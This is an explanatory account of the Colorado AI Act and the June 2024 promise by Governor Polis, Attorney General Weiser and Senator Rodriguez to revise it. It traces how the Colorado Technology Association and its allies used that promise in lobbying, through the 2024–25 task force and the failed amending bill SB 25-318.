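# The Colorado Technology Association and the June 2024 promise to revise the Colorado AI Act

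## The 2024 law and the letter promising to revise it

The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) was a law on the use of artificial intelligence in high-stakes decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, making Colorado the first state with a comprehensive AI law (the law firm Mayer Brown, *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill*, 2024). Its duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. On 13 June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, published an open letter promising to revise the law before its duties began. The Colorado Technology Association (CTA), the state's technology trade group, later relied on that promise in its lobbying. The duties never took effect, and in May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI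 regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

### What the law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability. Because the definition covered impact as well as treatment, a business could break the law without meaning to discriminate.

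Most of the duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so a tool that scored job applications would probably have been high-risk even if a recruiter made the final choice. Calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and other listed everyday technologies were not high-risk unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one.

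The definition of an AI system was much wider, covering any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Industry complained about this breadth throughout, although meeting the definition triggered only one duty on its own, which was to tell consumers that they were interacting with an AI system where that was not obvious.

Both developers (businesses that build or substantially modify AI systems) and deployers (businesses that use high-risk ones) had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A business that met the law's specific requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care, which left the attorney general to show otherwise. For developers of high-risk systems, the main requirements were to:

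- give deployers documentation on the system's training data, limitations, intended uses and testing for discrimination, sufficient for an impact assessment;
- publish a summary of their high-risk systems and of how they managed the risks;
- report discrimination risks to the attorney general and to known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had caused, or had probably caused, algorithmic discrimination.

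Deployers had to:

- run a risk management programme, and complete an impact assessment (a written review of the system's purpose, data and discrimination risks) at least once a year and after any substantial modification;
- tell people in advance that a high-risk system would play a part in a decision about them;
- after an adverse decision, give the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible;
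- publish a summary of the high-risk systems they used, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that one had caused algorithmic discrimination.

The law partly exempted small deployers. A business with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk programme, its own impact assessment and the public summary if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the developer's stated uses and passed the developer's impact assessment on to consumers. It still had to give people notices, reasons and an appeal, and report discrimination to the attorney general.

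Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and individuals could not sue under it. Businesses had no right to cure, which is a set period for correcting a violation before the state can sue. But they had a defence if they found and fixed the problem themselves, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised risk management framework. The attorney general could also write rules filling in most of the details.

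### CTA and the fight over the bill

The Colorado Technology Association (CTA) was founded in 1994, according to its Built In company profile. It describes its mission as being the "voice and champion for technology companies of all sizes". It had more than 300 member companies when Polis signed the law and now has more than 400. The investors it lists include Google and Comcast, but also Bank of America, United Airlines and the dialysis company DaVita, so it also represents large businesses that are more likely to be deployers than developers. The Consumer Technology Association, a separate national body with the same initials, took a harder line on this bill.

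CTA's formal position was that legislators should amend the bill. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that CTA's representative asked for changes at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 24 April 2024, as did representatives of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the attorney general's office and the governor's technology office. Jon Nordmark of Iterate AI and Patrick Geselbracht of Slalom spoke for CTA at the House committee hearing on 4 May, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) records both as testifying "to amend". FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists CTA's lobbying firm as "Amending" from 18 April to the end of June. It also lists lobbyists for Google, Microsoft and Salesforce as "Amending", and the Consumer Technology Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce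 as "Opposing".

An "amend" position could cover a wide range of demands, though. The state's general business lobby also took one, and according to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Technology Alliance Meets During Final Weeks of Session* (2024), it wanted to turn the bill into a task force, which would have meant no new duties for anyone that year. The governor's technology office also offered to support a task force. CTA's "amend" position is therefore weak evidence of how much of the bill it would have accepted.

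Rodriguez kept pursuing the bill, partly because he thought it could be corrected later. At the April hearing he told senators that if conflicts remained, "we have another year to come back and do tweaks". The bill went from introduction to final passage in four weeks, and the House approved it by 41 votes to 22 on 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

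Several groups asked Polis to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote on 7 May, the day before the final votes, that nobody had properly assessed the bill's effects. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, complained on 10 May about "extensive disclosure requirements". The Consumer Technology Association also urged Polis to reject the bill, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

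CTA wrote to Polis as well, on 16 May, the day before he signed. In the passages that The Colorado Sun (2024) quoted, CTA called the process "rushed" and many of the requirements "vague and very broad". The newspaper did not report that CTA asked for a veto. CTA worried that the definition of AI could cover all software. That is a fair reading of the definition alone, but the high-risk test exempted ordinary programs from most of the duties. CTA also argued that people who could not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them would appeal any decision they disliked, "simply because it was adverse". The text of the law supported this concern, because an adverse decision gave a person the right to appeal without alleging discrimination.

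### From the signature to the letter

Polis had signalled that he would sign. After the session ended, he told reporters that the 2026 start date left "ample time" for improvements. When he signed, he attached a letter to legislators saying he did so "with reservations". In the passage that Pluribus News quoted, he objected to a "complex compliance regime" with only narrow exceptions for small deployers. He also warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition, and asked those concerned to "fine tune the provisions" before 2026. According to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), he wanted the legislature to amend the law in line with evidence-based recommendations if Congress did not act.

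The worry about a patchwork arose because Colorado was left alone with its law. Rodriguez had drafted his bill alongside a near-identical one in Connecticut, hoping that the pair would become a template for other states, but the Connecticut bill died after the state's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened to veto it.

On 24 May, a week after the signing, sixteen organisations responded to Polis's statement by asking for a stakeholder process to rewrite the law, perhaps through an interim legislative task force. In the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), they thanked him for his concerns and called the law "not ready for implementation". They added that a late start date would not by itself reduce the risk to businesses, and that the attorney general's broad power to make rules increased the uncertainty. The signers included the national technology lobby TechNet, the Colorado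 Hospital Association, and Chamber of Progress, which had wanted a veto two weeks earlier. CTA is not among the listed signers. The reason is not public, but its absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because CTA had just sent Polis its own letter with much the same complaints.

Pressure from individual executives seems to have mattered more. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), talks about changing the law began in early June, after state officials heard an outcry from about 200 technology executives and venture capitalists. They had written to Polis of their "collective concern", as reported in Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law*. The group included Dan Caruso, founding chief executive of the telecoms company Zayo; Bryan Leach, head of the consumer app company Ibotta; and the investors Brad Feld and David Cohen, who had founded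 the start-up accelerator Techstars with Polis. Polis knew these people from the industry in which he had made his own career. Caruso said he had learned of the bill only after it became law, when confused investors and companies began calling.

On 4 June, Rodriguez was still praising the law as a model of responsible AI policy in a press release on Manny for Colorado, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024). Nine days later, he signed a letter listing its faults.

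### What the signers promised

Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez addressed their letter "to innovators, consumers, and all those interested in the AI space". They began with the law's purpose, affirming that discrimination is wrong and that businesses that discriminate should be held accountable. Their main promise was that, "starting today", officials and senior legislators "will engage in a process" to revise the law and limit its unintended consequences, ahead of the 2025 session and well before February 2026. This process would run alongside the legislature's task force on AI.

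The three men then accepted industry's view of the problem. They wrote that home-grown businesses had warned that a broad definition of AI, combined with proactive disclosure (a duty to report information without waiting for an investigation), could impose prohibitive costs, leading to lost jobs and less investment. They promised to "focus on improvements" in five areas.

They would narrow the definition of AI systems to "the most high-risk systems" and align it with federal measures and the laws of other states that have large technology sectors. The letter contains no new definition. Most of the duties already applied only to high-risk systems, so a revision would have had to shrink that category to make much difference, for instance by tightening the "substantial factor" test.

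The signers promised to focus regulation on developers of high-risk systems, and much less on smaller companies that use AI in software they buy from others. This would go well beyond the law's existing exemption, under which small deployers still had to give notices and handle appeals. The signers did not say how small a company had to be to qualify, or what duties large deployers such as banks and hospital groups would still have.

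The letter promised to replace proactive disclosure with a "traditional enforcement regime", in which the attorney general investigates after the fact. This pointed at least to the end of the 90-day reports to the attorney general, and probably of the public summaries. Impact assessments were harder to classify, because deployers kept them on file and handed them over only on request. The letter also left open whether the notices to consumers counted as proactive disclosure. The promise was odd for Weiser to make because, according to TSS Colorado, the attorney general's office had testified that the bill contained too few guardrails.

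The signers proposed "making clear" that the consumer's right of appeal meant a right to bring suspected discrimination to the attorney general, and added that people could also go to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission. This would have changed the law rather than clarified it. SB 24-205 gave people an appeal against the decision itself, with a human reviewer where feasible, and contained no appeal to the attorney general. Under the proposal, someone refused a flat by a scoring tool would have lost the chance to have a person reconsider the refusal, and could instead have filed a complaint that might lead to an investigation. This is the clearest loss for consumers among the letter's changes, and it answered the objection that CTA had raised on 16 May.

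The fifth area was "considering other measures," particularly with early-stage companies in mind, to make Colorado the most welcoming place for technological innovation while still preventing discrimination.

At the end of the letter, the signers agreed that state-by-state regulation burdens technology companies and said they intended the law to signal to federal policymakers that states wanted a national framework. They would "work to ensure" that Colorado's rules matched forthcoming regulation elsewhere and placed no unique burdens on Colorado businesses, and to that end would "remain open to delays" in implementation. Connecticut's bill had already failed, so it was unclear which state's rules Colorado would wait for.

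The promises vary in strength, which matters for anyone who later wanted to hold the three men to them. "Will engage", "will focus" and "will work to ensure" are firm, but they promise only effort, so the signers could keep all of them and the law could still go unchanged. The letter gives a direction of change for four of its five areas. In the fifth, the signers commit only to considering further measures, and they promise only to be open to a delay. A company hoping for a later start date therefore had less to rely on than one hoping for a narrower definition. The letter contains no draft text and sets no date for a bill.

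### Why the letter bound nobody

Even the firm promises had no legal force, because only the General Assembly, Colorado's legislature, could amend the statute. It was not due to meet again until January 2025. The governor or the legislature could have called a special session sooner, though The Colorado Sun described that as highly unlikely.

Each signer controlled only part of the process. Polis could sign or veto any bill that reached him. Weiser could write rules under the existing law and choose which cases to bring, which might have softened the law in practice, but he could not remove a duty that the statute imposed. Rodriguez could sponsor a new bill and, as majority leader, help it pass, though he had only one of the Senate's 35 votes. The letter referred to the "direction" of the governor and legislative leadership, but Rodriguez was the only legislator who signed it. The House sponsors,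 Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, did not. Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, signed later, which broadened the political support but added no vote in the legislature.

The letter carried political weight because the governor, who would sign any amendment, the attorney general, who would enforce it, and the senator best placed to sponsor it had all said publicly that the law needed changing, and roughly how.

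### First reactions

Caruso welcomed the letter but told The Colorado Sun, "That letter is the first step of the process. Not the last step." He was waiting for the law to be changed early the next year, and in the meantime he wanted investors to hear that Colorado was still a good place to put money. His main example of the problem was weak. He said that a grocery store using AI at the till to scan and add up goods could face new reporting requirements. But adding up a bill is not a decision in any of the eight fields the law covered, so at most the store would have had to tell customers that they were dealing with an AI system. His broader point, that investors were already uneasy, did not depend on the example.

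In response to the promise of revision, Doug Johnson, a representative of the Consumer Technology Association, told Colorado Politics that the association looked forward to working with policymakers "on repealing SB 205". He argued that AI should be regulated nationally and that civil rights and consumer protection laws already applied to automated systems. The letter does not mention repeal, and its signers restated the law's aim before listing its defects.

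Any public statement CTA made about the letter that June is hard to find. Neither The Colorado Sun nor Colorado Politics quoted one in its report on the announcement. CTA's own letter of 16 May is the best evidence of its views at the time.

The sharpest criticism came from Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. In May he had called the law about as good as he could hope for, given its origins in a model bill that he attributed to a human-resources software company. He now told The Colorado Sun that the proposed changes "would completely neuter the law" and that labour and consumer groups would strongly oppose them. Read narrowly, the letter would have kept the duty of reasonable care and the developers' documentation, so "completely" is too strong. But if "after the fact" enforcement also meant an end to consumer notices and impact assessments,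 people would seldom have known that an AI system had judged them, and the attorney general would have had little information to use in an investigation.

Scherer also objected that the governor, the attorney general and the Senate majority leader had announced the direction of reform before the first meeting of the legislature's task force, on which labour and consumer groups had seats.

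## What the Colorado Technology Association asked for in December 2024

On 20 December 2024, CTA and two partners gave the legislature's AI Impact Task Force a 17-page draft of amendments to the Colorado AI Act. The partners were TechNet, the national technology lobby, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the state's general business lobby. The three groups opened their slides with the June 2024 letter. Some of their amendments carried out the letter's promises and others went well past them, but the draft left out the promised relief for small businesses.

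### The task force

Polis signed the act creating the task force on 6 June 2024, shortly before the letter, according to LegiScan's *CO HB1468* (2024). The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) turned an existing task force on facial recognition into a 26-seat body to propose protections for consumers and workers from AI and automated decision systems. Its subjects included the definitions of key terms, disclosure duties and ways to measure algorithmic discrimination. It had to report to the legislature's Joint Technology Committee and the governor's office by 1 February 2025.

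Rodriguez chaired it, and the House sponsor, Brianna Titone, was vice-chair. Polis appointed CTA's president, Brittany Morris Saunders, to the seat for an organisation representing small businesses that develop or deploy AI, according to the Kiowa County Press' *Latest Colorado Boards and Commissions Appointments announced*. He gave another business seat to Loren Furman, the Colorado Chamber's president. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado Chamber President and CEO Loren Furman Appointed to Artificial Intelligence Impact* (2024) credits her with a "critical role" in negotiating SB 24-205. Ruthie Barko, who spoke for TechNet at the October meeting, was also a member. All three groups behind the draft therefore had someone on the body that heard it.

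Their opponents also sat on the task force. House Speaker Julie McCluskie's appointees (McCluskie, 2024) included Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who presented the public interest case on 20 December. McCluskie also gave the developers' seat to Jon Nordmark, who had testified for CTA in May. Because so many members were interested parties, the task force worked more like a negotiation than an expert panel.

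### The presentation

Mark Champoux presented for the three groups. The slide after the title in Champoux (2024), *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, is headed "June Statement from Governor, AG, and Senator Rodriguez". Rodriguez, who had signed that statement, was chairing the meeting, so the amendments appeared as a way to keep his promise.

The next slide listed the groups' five key proposals: narrower definitions, a complaint to the attorney general in place of the consumer's appeal, a right to cure, disclosure to the attorney general only where there was reasonable cause to investigate, and an end to mandatory self-reporting. All but the right to cure had a basis in the letter.

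A coalition of thirteen labour, civil rights and consumer organisations, including the Colorado AFL-CIO and the ACLU of Colorado, had the next hour of the meeting. Earlier that month it had published a letter (Consumer Federation of America, 2024) urging policymakers to keep the law's main protections and add to them. In its slides for the meeting, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, the coalition warned that many provisions industry disliked were already compromises, and that if industry reopened them, labour and consumer groups would push for changes in the other direction.

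### Requests that followed the letter

The groups left the definition of AI systems alone, although the letter had promised to narrow it and CTA had complained in May that it was too broad. They instead sought to narrow the definitions that determined which systems carried duties, because that would have more effect. The coalition also thought the general definition was hardly worth arguing over, since it mattered only for the duty to tell people they were dealing with an AI system. The draft would have narrowed that duty too, by limiting "developer" to those who build high-risk systems. A company that made only ordinary chatbots would then have had no duty to disclose them.

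*Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, would have made the law's list of consequential decisions shorter and more exact. Employment decisions would have counted only if they significantly affected hiring, promotion, termination or pay, and housing decisions only if they concerned buying or renting a primary residence. The proposals would apparently have removed legal services from the list. The groups wanted these changes because, they said, vague terms had made businesses unsure whether the law covered them.

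The groups also proposed exceptions to the definition of a high-risk system. One covered any system intended to "perform a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to a consequential decision. A tool that scored job applications before a recruiter read them might well have fit that description, so the exception could have removed one of the law's central cases. The only reason the groups gave for it was clarity.

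The groups wanted to define algorithmic discrimination, a term the letter did not mention, as a violation of existing state or federal anti-discrimination law. They considered the original wording, "unlawful differential treatment or impact," too vague. The change might have been small, since that wording already required the treatment or impact to be unlawful.

The coalition wanted the law to cover more systems. It cited a California definition covering automated outputs that assist or replace human judgment, and a Texas bill covering any factor a decision-maker was meant to consider. Gedye told Colorado Public Radio that the law should cover a system if it "could influence the outcome of the ultimate decision" (*As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination, privacy and consumer groups*, 2024).

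The draft's disclosure provisions closely followed the letter. SB 24-205 let the attorney general demand a developer's documentation or a deployer's impact assessments without giving a reason. Under the draft, he would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the business had broken the law. The draft would also have ended the 90-day reports to him, though developers would apparently still have had to warn their deployers. The groups argued that the attorney general would then receive documents suited to actual investigations, and that making a company report itself for discrimination "may be legally problematic".

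The letter did not specify what else counted as proactive disclosure, and the groups asked for fairly modest changes there. They proposed keeping the advance notice to consumers and the public summaries, with looser rules on where and how to publish them. They also proposed keeping impact assessments but requiring no more than one a year, even if the system changed substantially between assessments.

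The scheme was weak because it would have given the attorney general fewer ways to find reasonable cause. The coalition mainly argued that people often do not know which companies use automated decision systems, or how they use them. Without self-reports, the attorney general would have depended largely on complaints from people who had little evidence of what had gone wrong.

The draft's treatment of the appeal made this worse. A deployer would have told a rejected person that an AI system had been a substantial factor in the decision, which system it was, and that they could report concerns to the attorney general. The attorney general would have had to set up a procedure for these reports and use them in deciding whether to investigate. The groups said this would help him spot trends across companies and industries.

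The renumbering in the draft implies that the right to the main reasons for a decision and the right to correct wrong data would have disappeared along with the appeal. The letter had mentioned neither. If a screening tool had confused a rental applicant with someone else, the landlord would not have had to explain the refusal or correct the record. CTA had objected in May that people would appeal too readily, which is a reason to limit appeals but not to withhold explanations or leave errors in place.

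The coalition wanted to keep appeals and remove an exception that let a company refuse an appeal if it was "not in the best interest of the consumer". It also wanted explanations to include what people could do to get a different result, as Minnesota's privacy law requires for some automated decisions.

### Requests that went past the letter

The biggest addition was the right to cure. Before suing, the attorney general would have had to describe the violation and the steps needed to fix it, then wait 90 days. The groups said they were restoring a right from earlier versions of the bill, but the earlier right was much narrower. The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Engrossed* (2024) describes a 60-day period, available for only one year and only if the enforcing authority thought a cure was possible. The groups' version had no end date and no such condition.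 They argued that the state should not punish businesses acting in good faith for missing technical requirements of a novel law, but that argument supports a temporary grace period better than a permanent one.

The coalition thought the existing defence for businesses that found and fixed their own violations was too generous. It proposed limiting the defence to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered.

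The groups also wanted developers to guard only against "known" risks of discrimination, instead of "known or reasonably foreseeable" ones. They complained that the law required developers to predict how others would use their systems, which was only partly true. As enacted, the duty of care covered only risks from a system's intended and contracted uses, although some of the documentation duties extended to foreseeable uses. The change would also have rewarded developers for testing less, because they would have known of fewer risks.

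Under the association's proposal, developers and deployers that complied with the law's specific requirements would have conclusively met the duty of reasonable care. The law gave them only a rebuttable presumption, so a business could not be certain that it had done enough.

The coalition wanted to drop the reasonable care standard and prohibit the sale or use of discriminatory systems. It argued that civil rights law generally forbids discrimination no matter how careful a business has been, and that a laxer standard for AI made little sense when one biased system could harm thousands or millions of people. The two sides therefore wanted to change the enacted law in opposite directions.

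The groups proposed that the attorney general keep his authority to interpret and clarify the law, and that he could write rules to implement it but not to add to its requirements. They argued that a wider power could breach Colorado's nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much of its law-making power the legislature can hand to the executive. They were probably objecting mainly to a phrase that made the presumption of reasonable care depend on meeting "any additional requirements" in the rules.

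SB 24-205 let businesses withhold trade secrets. The groups wanted to extend this to all "confidential or proprietary information", though a business would still have had to say when it was withholding something. They said that some sensitive information falls outside the legal definition of a trade secret, and cited similar wording in Connecticut's failed bill. The coalition replied that the original Colorado bill had contained the same phrase and that removing it had been part of a compromise. It argued that the phrase would have let companies withhold anything they chose to label confidential. If industry reopened the question, the coalition said, it would ask for the trade secret exemption to be removed as well.

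The draft would have entirely exempted creditors covered by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, from SB 24-205. The existing law already treated banks as compliant, but only if regulators examined them under AI rules at least as strict as Colorado's. The groups dropped that condition for creditors and gave clarity as their only reason. Elsewhere in the draft, they argued that federal regulators already oversaw financial models and required testing for bias. That may justify exempting lending decisions, but the exemption covered a creditor's whole business, so as written it would also have let a lender use an AI hiring tool without following the law.

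Finally, the groups asked for a one-year delay, to 1 February 2027. The letter's signers had been open to a delay only to match other states' rules, but the groups did not attach that condition.

### What the draft left open

No amendment in the draft carries out the letter's promise to small companies that use AI in software they buy. Champoux listed "small business exceptions" among the proposals "subject to further review", which is surprising because CTA's president held the task force's small-business seat. Small deployers would have gained from the right to cure and the end of appeals, but so would the largest banks and employers.

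Differences within the industry may explain the gap. In October, representatives of Google, Microsoft and IBM came to the task force to support the law and suggest changes, while people from smaller local companies argued heatedly with task force members, according to Summit Daily's *Google, Microsoft seem OK with Colorado’s controversial AI law* (2024). Relief for small deployers could have left developers with more of the work, and some developers belonged to the groups making the proposal. The coalition considered the existing exemption too broad. It said that the 50-employee threshold was far higher than in other civil rights and consumer laws, and that a small company using AI on large numbers of people should not qualify.

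The letter's signers had also promised to focus regulation on developers, but the groups proposed cutting developers' duties too. Besides limiting the duty of care to known risks, they proposed reducing the documentation that developers must give deployers. They also wanted to remove the reference to dataset cards, which describe the data behind a system, because the cards might reveal trade secrets. A small business that buys its software depends on the developer for this kind of information, so these cuts would have worked against the companies the signers meant to help.

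The third gap was the test of whether an AI output was a "substantial factor" in a decision. No other definition did more to determine how widely the law applied, but the groups marked their proposal as pending and supplied no new wording. The coalition argued in advance against any narrower test, such as one covering only a "controlling factor", which it said would "eviscerate" the law. It reasoned that companies would decide for themselves whether their systems met the test. It argued that a company that decided its system did not would tell nobody, and no outsider would know enough to challenge that conclusion.

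As evidence, the coalition cited New York City's law on AI hiring tools, which applies only where a tool largely replaces human judgment. According to Colorado Public Radio, a study from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab found low compliance, because employers had generally decided that the law did not cover their tools. The coalition went further, saying that companies had "almost totally ignored" the law. Low disclosure alone does not prove that, since some employers may really have been outside the law's scope. But the inability to tell those employers from ones ignoring the law is the problem the coalition described.

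### How the task force sorted the disputes

The task force held its last meeting on 31 January 2025 and released its report the following Monday, according to Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025). The report mainly recommended more discussion. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorts the proposed changes into four categories. The first, for changes with apparent consensus, contains only "a handful of relatively minor" ones, without examples. The table shows where the main disputes fell among the other three.

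| Issue | Addressed in the June 2024 letter? | Task force's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions are consequential | Indirectly | Agreement achievable with more time |
| Exemptions for particular systems and businesses | Indirectly | Agreement achievable with more time |
| Documents that developers give deployers | No | Agreement achievable with more time |
| Timing of impact assessments | No | Agreement achievable with more time |
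| Definition of algorithmic discrimination | No | Depends on changes elsewhere in the law |
| Information for the attorney general | Yes | Depends on changes elsewhere in the law |
| Definition of "substantial factor" | Indirectly | Firm disagreement |
| Consumer's right to appeal | Yes | Firm disagreement |
| Small-business exemption | Yes | Firm disagreement |
| Duty of care | No | Firm disagreement |
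| Right to cure | No | Firm disagreement |
| Trade secrets | No | Firm disagreement |
| Attorney general's rulemaking | No | Firm disagreement |
| Start date | Only as a possibility | Firm disagreement |

Two of the letter's clearest commitments, on appeals and small businesses, ended in firm disagreement. Eight months after the June announcement, labour and consumer groups still had not accepted its direction. There was more room for compromise on reporting to the attorney general. The task force thought some members might accept less reporting if consumers received better notices and explanations, but the industry draft would have cut all three.

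A 30 January draft of the Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025) still listed trade secrets, rulemaking and the start date among the issues on which agreement looked achievable. The final report listed all three under firm disagreement.

The last meeting suggests why, at least for trade secrets. According to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*, industry members argued that disclosure could expose proprietary information to competitors and foreign adversaries, and cited the recent progress of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Public interest members answered that disclosure was meant to check that companies obeyed the law, not to publish their secrets. Members also argued over whether to extend the small-business exemption to developers. One member proposed replacing it with requirements that varied by company size, while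 Titone thought a company's impact mattered more than its size.

Rodriguez assured the members that talks would continue and that the legislature would eventually amend the law.

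## How industry used the promise in 2025

The June 2024 letter gave CTA and its allies a strong bargaining position in 2025. The governor and the attorney general had already agreed that the Colorado AI Act was faulty and promised to revise it, but the legislature had not yet done so. Industry could therefore reject a bill that addressed only some of its complaints and ask for more time.

The start date of 1 February 2026 put pressure on both sides. Businesses would have to comply with the full 2024 law if industry held out for changes and got none. If the law's sponsors refused to compromise, Polis and Weiser would have to carry out a law they had publicly criticised, and schools and local governments that used AI would also face its costs.

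The letter's contribution must be partly inferred. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, quoted it to argue for a delay. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) compared the legislature's failure with the letter's promise, made nearly a year earlier. CTA had opened its December slides with the letter, but its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, did not mention it in any of the remarks that Colorado reporters quoted in 2025.

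### What SB 25-318 offered

Rodriguez introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. Titone was the House sponsor. The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) with what CTA, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber requested in December.

| Issue | Industry's request | SB 25-318 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Define as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law | Same |
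| Duty of reasonable care | Narrow it, and treat compliance with specific rules as proof | Remove it |
| 90-day reports to the attorney general | Remove | Remove |
| Consumer's appeal | Replace with a complaint to the attorney general | Keep only for some decisions based on wrong data or unlawful information |
| Attorney general's access to documents | Only with reasonable cause | On request, as before |
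| Start date | 1 February 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties, but 1 May 2026 for notices about decisions |

The bill's largest concession would have limited the duties on risk programmes, impact assessments, corrections and appeals to cases where an AI output was the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning that no person with power to change the outcome had meaningfully considered the data. If a recruiter read the applications and could overrule a scoring tool, the employer would have been exempt from all four duties. The table omits this concession because industry had supplied no wording for it in December. Labour and consumer groups had argued that month that narrowing the "substantial factor" test would destroy the law.

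The bill also included the relief for small businesses that industry's draft had left out. From January 2027, a deployer with fewer than 500 employees could have skipped the same four duties and the public summary if it used the system as the developer intended and met other conditions. The limit would have fallen to 250 employees in 2028 and to 100 in 2029, which was still twice the 2024 law's threshold. Until spring 2027, employers of any size that used AI only to hire outside candidates would also have been exempt, on similar conditions.

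Some of the bill's other provisions would have made compliance harder. Before a decision, deployers would have had to name the AI system and its developer, and explain which aspects of a person's life the system analysed, how it analysed them and why they were relevant. Deployers would have been barred from using a system if they could not give accurate notices. Impact assessments would also have had to cover possible breaches of labour and privacy law. Industry had asked for 90 days to cure a violation, but the bill allowed seven, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025).

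### The hearing of 5 May

A week later, Rodriguez brought the bill to the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee with an amendment replacing its whole text. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that he planned to make the law take effect on 14 April 2026, ten weeks later than scheduled. The 2026 session would run from 14 January to mid-May, so the law would have taken effect about a month before the session ended, which would have kept the pressure on industry to settle.

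CTA sent four witnesses, including Saunders and Jon Nordmark, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) lists all four as opposed. In 2024, CTA had asked only for amendments to the original bill, but it now opposed a bill meant to soften the resulting law. TechNet, its partner in the December draft, testified "to amend", as did the Colorado Bankers Association. The Colorado AFL-CIO was neutral.

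Saunders asked the senators to "please extend this out to the end of next year". She said Colorado was still the only state with such a law, because other states had postponed their bills or their governors had vetoed them, and that this threatened the state's competitiveness. She also cited technical problems with implementation. Her point about competitiveness matched the letter's promise to avoid unique burdens on Colorado businesses, though she is not quoted as making the connection.

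Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill was an improvement. She answered that CTA had put that question to its board and did not take opposition lightly. If the board had thought the bill was better, she said, CTA would have asked for amendments instead of opposing it.

That verdict is surprising because the bill, as introduced, removed the duty of care and most of the reporting to the state. It makes more sense if the board was comparing the bill with a long delay followed by a better bill, which the support of Polis and Weiser made realistic, but Saunders did not give that reason. The board may also have disliked the new notices, or Rodriguez's amendment may have reversed some of the concessions, though the hearing summary does not describe the amendment.

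Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, told the committee, "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted." She said it was still not enough because technology companies could not agree on how the state should regulate them. Seth Sternberg, head of the technology firm Honor and a task force member, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch" that would damage all Colorado businesses.

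Forseth's figure is impossible to check without an agreed list of demands, but the bill's text supports her broader claim that labour had given up a great deal. Her explanation also has support. Andrews (2025), in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, reported that David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, blamed the bill's failure partly on a dispute between developers and deployers over which of them should be responsible for a model's uses after its release.

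Some of industry's objections were specific. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association said the bill's exemption for anti-fraud systems did not cover consequential decisions, which now included denying someone a good or service. She said banks would have to notify customers whenever they blocked a payment as suspected fraud. Others at the hearing complained that "consequential decision" was still too broad and the notices too intrusive, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025).

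Weiser's written testimony made the most direct use of the promise. It quoted the pledge to "engage in a process to revise the new law", called SB 25-318 inadequate, and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not substantially fix the law before the session ended. The June letter had promised revision but expressed only openness to a delay, and Weiser now treated the unfinished revision as a reason for the delay.

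He also gave more detail than the letter had about the law he wanted. It might require deployers at first only to disclose that they used AI in consequential decisions, leave any impact assessments to developers, and exempt young companies. He warned that policing so many deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. This was valuable support for CTA's request because he was the only official who could enforce the law.

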